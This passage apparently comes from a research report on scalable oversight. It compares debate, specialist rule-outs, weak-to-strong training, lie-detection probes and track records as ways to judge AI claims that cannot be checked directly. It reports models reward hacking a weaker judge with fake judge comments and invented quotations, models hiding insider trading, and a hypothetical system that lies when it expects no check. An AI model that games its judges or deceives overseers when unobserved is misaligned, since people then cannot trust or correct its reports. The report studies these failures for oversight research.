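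Even METR's terms at Anthropic wouldn't let an evaluator check every private fact. They may be enough to check the 26% figure, which depends mainly on internal work records. But they exclude customer data, so an evaluator with the same terms at OpenAI couldn't read Buckmaster's Codex sessions and compare them with the training data. Buckmaster and Alpöge could consent to a search of their own sessions, and OpenAI would then have to give the same auditor access to its training records.

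## Claims that nobody can check directly

Suppose an AI system advises a laboratory not to publish a new safety technique because other developers would use it to justify building dangerous systems sooner, so publication would do more harm than good. No document settles this claim, and nobody can state it precisely enough to prove it. The laboratory can't test it by experiment, because there is only one AI industry and so nothing to compare it with. Waiting doesn't help much either, because even after ten years of seeing what followed the decision, nobody will know what would have happened if the laboratory had decided differently.

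Nobody can directly check conceptual arguments, such as one about whether good behavior under observation is a reason to trust a system, or many strategic judgements. A checker can separate out the parts that documents, proofs or experiments could settle, but the conclusion depends mainly on the rest. To judge the rest without a source, people have to rely on an assumption, either about how arguments work or about the system making them.

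Researchers test methods for judging such claims on questions with known answers, as in the sandwiching experiments described at the start of this report. In a first trial by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with an unreliable language model did about 10 percentage points better than the model alone. This is more encouraging than the result of Recchia and colleagues, whose freelancers would have done as well by accepting every answer. But Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants in each task for doing too well unaided to count as a non-expert.

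### Two systems argue and a weaker judge decides

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Training rewards the winner, which encourages each system to expose the other's mistakes. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole subject if the debaters can narrow their disagreement to a point the judge can decide.

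*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system goes through the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer objects that one step relies on a library function that behaves differently. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version. The judge now only has to find out which version is installed.

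That debate ends with a fact someone can look up. A debate about publishing the safety technique might end with how much a rival company's managers fear a scandal, and the judge could offer only an opinion on that. Without a source to check, debate relies on the assumptions that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one against an equally able opponent, and that the judge can decide correctly once the debaters have narrowed the question.

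*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported an early success. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. The table compares debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

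| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The model judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were more persuasive. This fits the assumption that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, at least when someone is arguing back.

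However, the story contained the answer to every question, and the debaters could quote it. The judges were using a form of retrieval in which the two debaters chose the passages. The experiment is good evidence that debate helps people use a source they can't read for themselves, but much weaker evidence that it helps them judge claims that have no source.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In some of their nine tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In others, including mathematics and logic questions, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when there was a hidden article, and even then it was no better than giving the judge the article. On the other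 tasks it helped slightly or not at all.

In the same study, the stronger model could choose which answer to defend. It convinced the judge about as often with a wrong answer as with a right one when it argued alone. When it faced an opponent, the judge rejected its wrong answers much more often and accepted its right ones slightly less often.

Consultancy is an easy method to beat. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out that hearing both sides should obviously be better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They also think judge accuracy is a poor measure of oversight. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed whatever it argued would have scored over 90% without overseeing anything.

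They instead measure how much a system gains by telling the truth. Suppose the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the system argues for it, and gives the false answer a probability of 0.6 when the system argues for that one. The gain is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. If the gain were negative, the system would do better by lying. Debate had the largest average gain in their small test of 100 mathematics questions. But to produce the lies, they had to tell models to defend answers already known to be wrong, and they acknowledge that a method may do well only in subjects where some answers are known to be wrong.

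### Debate experiments in 2026

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a judge from whom nothing is hidden. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two.

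The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. One critique worked as well as several rounds of argument, so the method takes less work. As Elasky and colleagues say, five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but anyone planning to use debate could check these two conditions first. For code, they can do this by running tests. But for advice about publishing a safety technique, nobody has the answers needed to show that the critic is better than the judge, and the judge has no easy way to check an objection.

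In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, using rewards from a weaker judge model that didn't have the answers. The model soon learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments written as if they came from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell.

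The researchers then trained the same model as a critic as well, rewarding it for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters because developers without the correct answers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and they should stop training.

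The critic learned to cheat as well. In early trials the judge favoured long critiques, and the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. The researchers then limited critiques to 150 words. When they made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. A judge can check an invented quotation against the solution, but would find it much harder to catch an invented account of a rival company's plans.

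Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 participants on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. They balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When participants heard from a single adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

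The improvement in the debate group is encouraging, but its final score of 57.6% is poor. Guessing would give 50%, and the percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too few to show that the score is better than guessing. Combining judges' answers by weighted voting did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but accuracy on those rose only from 50.6% to 58.4%, with a p-value of 1.0, so the experiment provides no real evidence of this.

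Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, possibly by chance. In panels of similar judges, discussion led judges in the minority to abandon right answers more often than to correct wrong ones. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, which is a good reason to avoid panels of copies of one model.

### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

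Even a perfectly fair judge can reach the wrong verdict if the honest debater can't find the mistake in the other's argument. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may have good independent reasons to reject the conclusion, but has to pick one step to attack. A random pick will be a correct step 99 times out of 100, and the dishonest debater will then win. The judge can't reject every such argument, because a sound argument with 100 steps would look the same.

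Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose in debates between people. The problem seems likely to affect arguments about strategy, which can contain dozens of plausible steps about companies, governments and future technology that neither side can settle.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose rules under which the honest debater doesn't have to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each one a probability. The prover must then argue that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither debater can find a mistake in the probabilities, the estimator wins.

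In the example, the estimator could give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent and all have to hold, the conclusion has only a 37% chance of being right (0.99¹⁰⁰). To defend the conclusion, the prover has to show that some steps are more than 99% likely to be right. A prover who doesn't know which step is wrong can't do this reliably.

A correct argument can also lose under these rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. The 100-step argument isn't stable, because raising the probability of each step from 99% to 100% would raise that of the conclusion from 37% to 100%. An argument with ten separate reasons, any three of which would be enough, is much more stable. An honest estimator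 can still defeat a false, unstable argument on average, so the method's mistake is to reject some good arguments. People seeking advice from an AI system would therefore do better to ask for several short, independent arguments than for one long chain.

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in its main theorem. It defines stability using the probability of each smaller claim by itself, whereas the earlier version used the probability of one smaller claim given others. The theorem also assumes that humans judge the smallest questions correctly. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and others showing that dishonest debaters could win if the judge makes systematic errors. Researchers could test this by planting one subtle mistake in each of many long conceptual arguments, then measuring how often judges accept the conclusion under each set of rules.

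### Specialists who can only rule answers out

If a question covers several fields, there may be no single judge who can answer it, but specialists may still be able to rule out some wrong answers. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient might be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such judgements.

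Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The checker picks a specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer is the one in their field. If the specialist says yes, the checker has a reference answer. If not, the checker has ruled out one option and can see whether the AI system chose it.

A system that answers correctly never chooses a ruled-out option. One that answers wrongly chooses it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. If q is the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out option, then

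accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four possible diagnoses, a system that avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time is right 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70% of the time. The other 30% of its answers are wrong, and a third of those, or 10% of all its answers, match the ruled-out diagnosis.

The method needs more judgements than ordinary grading. To match the precision that one reference answer gives when estimating an accuracy A, the checker needs 1 + (K − 2)/A ruled-out options. That is about four in the example, but 71 if there are 16 options and the system is right 20% of the time. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimate from ruled-out options alone was 11%, with a standard error of about 16 points, while ordinary grading gave 19%. The formula also multiplies the specialists' mistakes. If those mistakes shift q by two points, the estimated accuracy shifts by six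 points with four options and by 30 with 16.

No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the judgements from existing answer keys, which confirms that the formula works but not that specialists reliably know what to rule out. The method relies on that assumption instead of a source. Doctors could test this assumption by ruling out diagnoses in difficult cases before a biopsy or autopsy reveals the answer.

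The formula estimates accuracy over many questions and can't show whether a particular answer is right. It also needs a complete list of options with exactly one correct answer. The advice not to publish the safety technique doesn't fit this format. An economist could usefully check its assumptions about competition, and an engineer its assumptions about the technique. Even if neither found a problem, someone would still have to weigh the harm against the benefit, which is neither specialist's field.

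### Training on claims that people can check

Another approach is to reward a system for telling the truth on claims people can check and hope that it will be truthful about the rest. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied a related question in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a strong model on answers from a much weaker one, including its mistakes, to see whether the student would learn the task or copy the mistakes. They measured

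share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The strong models usually did better than the weak models that supervised them. GPT-4 performed close to GPT-3.5's level on standard language tasks when its supervisor was at GPT-2's level and the training method encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers. The method recovered much less of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer, which is closer to how developers train chatbots. GPT-4 may have done well on language tasks because it had already learned the necessary skills in its original training and only had to learn from the weak labels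 which task to do. Nobody knows whether a model has already learned to judge if publishing a safety technique does more harm than good.

Later work is encouraging but also gives reason for caution. Hase and colleagues found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. In the 2026 debate study by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could solve only 66.7% of the problems by itself, but a model trained only on the judge's verdicts reached 72.6%. With more training, the model learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses and became less accurate.

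Success on checkable claims can't confirm that a system will be truthful about uncheckable ones. Suppose one system reports what is true and another reports whatever its checkers would accept. If the checkers make no mistakes on the claims they can check, both systems give the same answers on those claims. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to have either system should still think so after 1,000 correct answers, because both would have produced them. The systems differ only on claims the checkers can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021).

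Researchers can get some evidence by using checkers of different strengths. They could train a system with feedback from students, then test it on questions where the students are confidently wrong and professors know better. If the system repeats the students' mistakes, it has learned to give answers its checkers will accept. A system that gives the professors' answers has passed a harder test, but it may still be reporting what professors would accept. Such tests can extend the evidence to harder claims, but not to claims that nobody can check. People have to assume that the system behaves the same way on those.

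One result gives some reason to expect truthfulness to carry over, at least in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues instructed their solver to give wrong answers but rewarded it for convincing the judge. During training, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly. They suggest this was the easier way to convince the judge. On a strategic question, telling a persuasive story might be easier than working out the truth, and the same training could then teach the system to tell persuasive stories.

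### Reading what a system believes

Researchers can also look for signs that a model's internal activity doesn't represent its claims as true. They usually use a probe, a small program trained on that activity. To train it, they give the model statements known to be true or false, record the activity as lists of numbers, and find a weighted sum that separates the true statements from the false ones. They then apply the same weights to the activity recorded for a new claim.

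A sincere system can still be wrong. Suppose that out of 100 claims, 70 are true, 20 are honest mistakes and 10 are lies. A perfect lie detector would remove the 10 lies but leave all 20 mistakes, raising the share of true claims from 70% to 78% (70 of 90). If the laboratory knows that the system sincerely believes publishing the safety technique would be harmful, it can rule out a lie, but it still doesn't know whether the advice is good.

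It is also hard to know what a probe has found. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues used a consistency check instead of labelled answers. They searched the model's internal activity for a pattern that gave a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 100%. But other patterns also have this property. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues showed that if a prompt included a character's opinion, the method could find that opinion instead of the model's own knowledge.

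In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on simple examples of honesty and deception, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as a model hiding insider trading (*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*). With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. False alarms would still be a problem if lies are rare. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 responses include 100 lies. The probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 1,000 honest responses, so only about 9% of its warnings would be right.

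*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) used a wider range of lies, with 72,863 examples of lies and honest responses from four models. The three detection methods it tested consistently missed certain kinds of lie, especially those that a reader couldn't recognise from the transcript alone. This is discouraging for uncheckable claims, because a reader of the system's advice to the laboratory couldn't tell from the text whether the system was lying.

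Anyone who uses a probe on such advice must assume that the model represents belief in the same way for strategic judgements as for the simple facts used to train the probe. Researchers could test this by training a model to hold a known opinion on a strategic question, rewarding it for hiding that opinion, and checking whether the probe detects the lie. They would know what the model had been trained to believe, even though nobody knew whether the opinion was right.

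### Judging a source by its record

People have long had to rely on experts they couldn't check. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give and how they answer each other
- whether other experts agree
- what qualified people think of their expertise, including their credentials
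- their interests and biases
- their track records, meaning how often they have been right on past claims that could be checked.

Most of this evidence is harder to use with AI systems. A novice who can't follow an argument may still notice which expert answers objections more easily, but Goldman warns that this might reflect only a polished manner. Training can produce such a manner, as it did when the critics learned to use bold text and emphatic language to persuade the judge. Agreement among copies of the same model adds little evidence, as with the forecasting panels described earlier. Biases are also harder to see, because a developer may not know which opinions its training has rewarded, whereas a human adviser's investments may be on file.

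Goldman thought track records were perhaps a novice's best evidence. A claim that only experts can judge today may become easy for anyone to check later. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, in 2130. Few people can work out now whether this is right, but anyone there at the time will be able to see. An astronomer who has correctly predicted many past eclipses gives novices good reason to believe the next prediction, even if they can't follow the calculations. Novices can judge a mechanic in the same way, by whether the car starts.

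The earlier calculation for a sample of 60 agent reports works for any number of claims checked without finding an error. If a checker finds no errors in n claims, and errors are independent, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 claims the limit is about 1%, since a system with a 1% error rate would make no errors in 300 claims only 4.9% of the time. A single error would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

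This limit applies only to claims like those the checker sampled. If the 300 claims were eclipse predictions, the record is strong evidence about the system's next eclipse prediction but almost none about its advice on whether to publish a safety technique. If ten of the system's strategic judgements later became checkable and proved correct, the error rate of its strategic advice could still be as high as 26%, since a system with that rate has about a 5% chance of getting ten out of ten. Combining those ten with the eclipse predictions in a single record of 310 would hide this uncertainty.

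A system could also build up a perfect record and then lie when it expects nobody to check. To prevent this, checkers can pick claims at random after the system has made them, including some that take a lot of work to check. The system then can't predict which of the checkable claims will be checked, but this method doesn't cover claims that nobody can check.

To use the record for those claims, people have to assume that the system's accuracy carries over from one kind of claim to another. They can test that assumption on judgements that were once uncheckable. For example, researchers could train a model only on documents written before a past diplomatic crisis and ask it what a rival government intended. Government archives that opened decades later might contain the answer. If the model was right about 99% of eclipses but only 70% of governments' intentions, a laboratory seeking strategic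 advice should give much more weight to the 70% figure. Even that figure may be too high for the advice about publishing, because an archive can reveal what a government intended but not what would have happened if it had acted differently.
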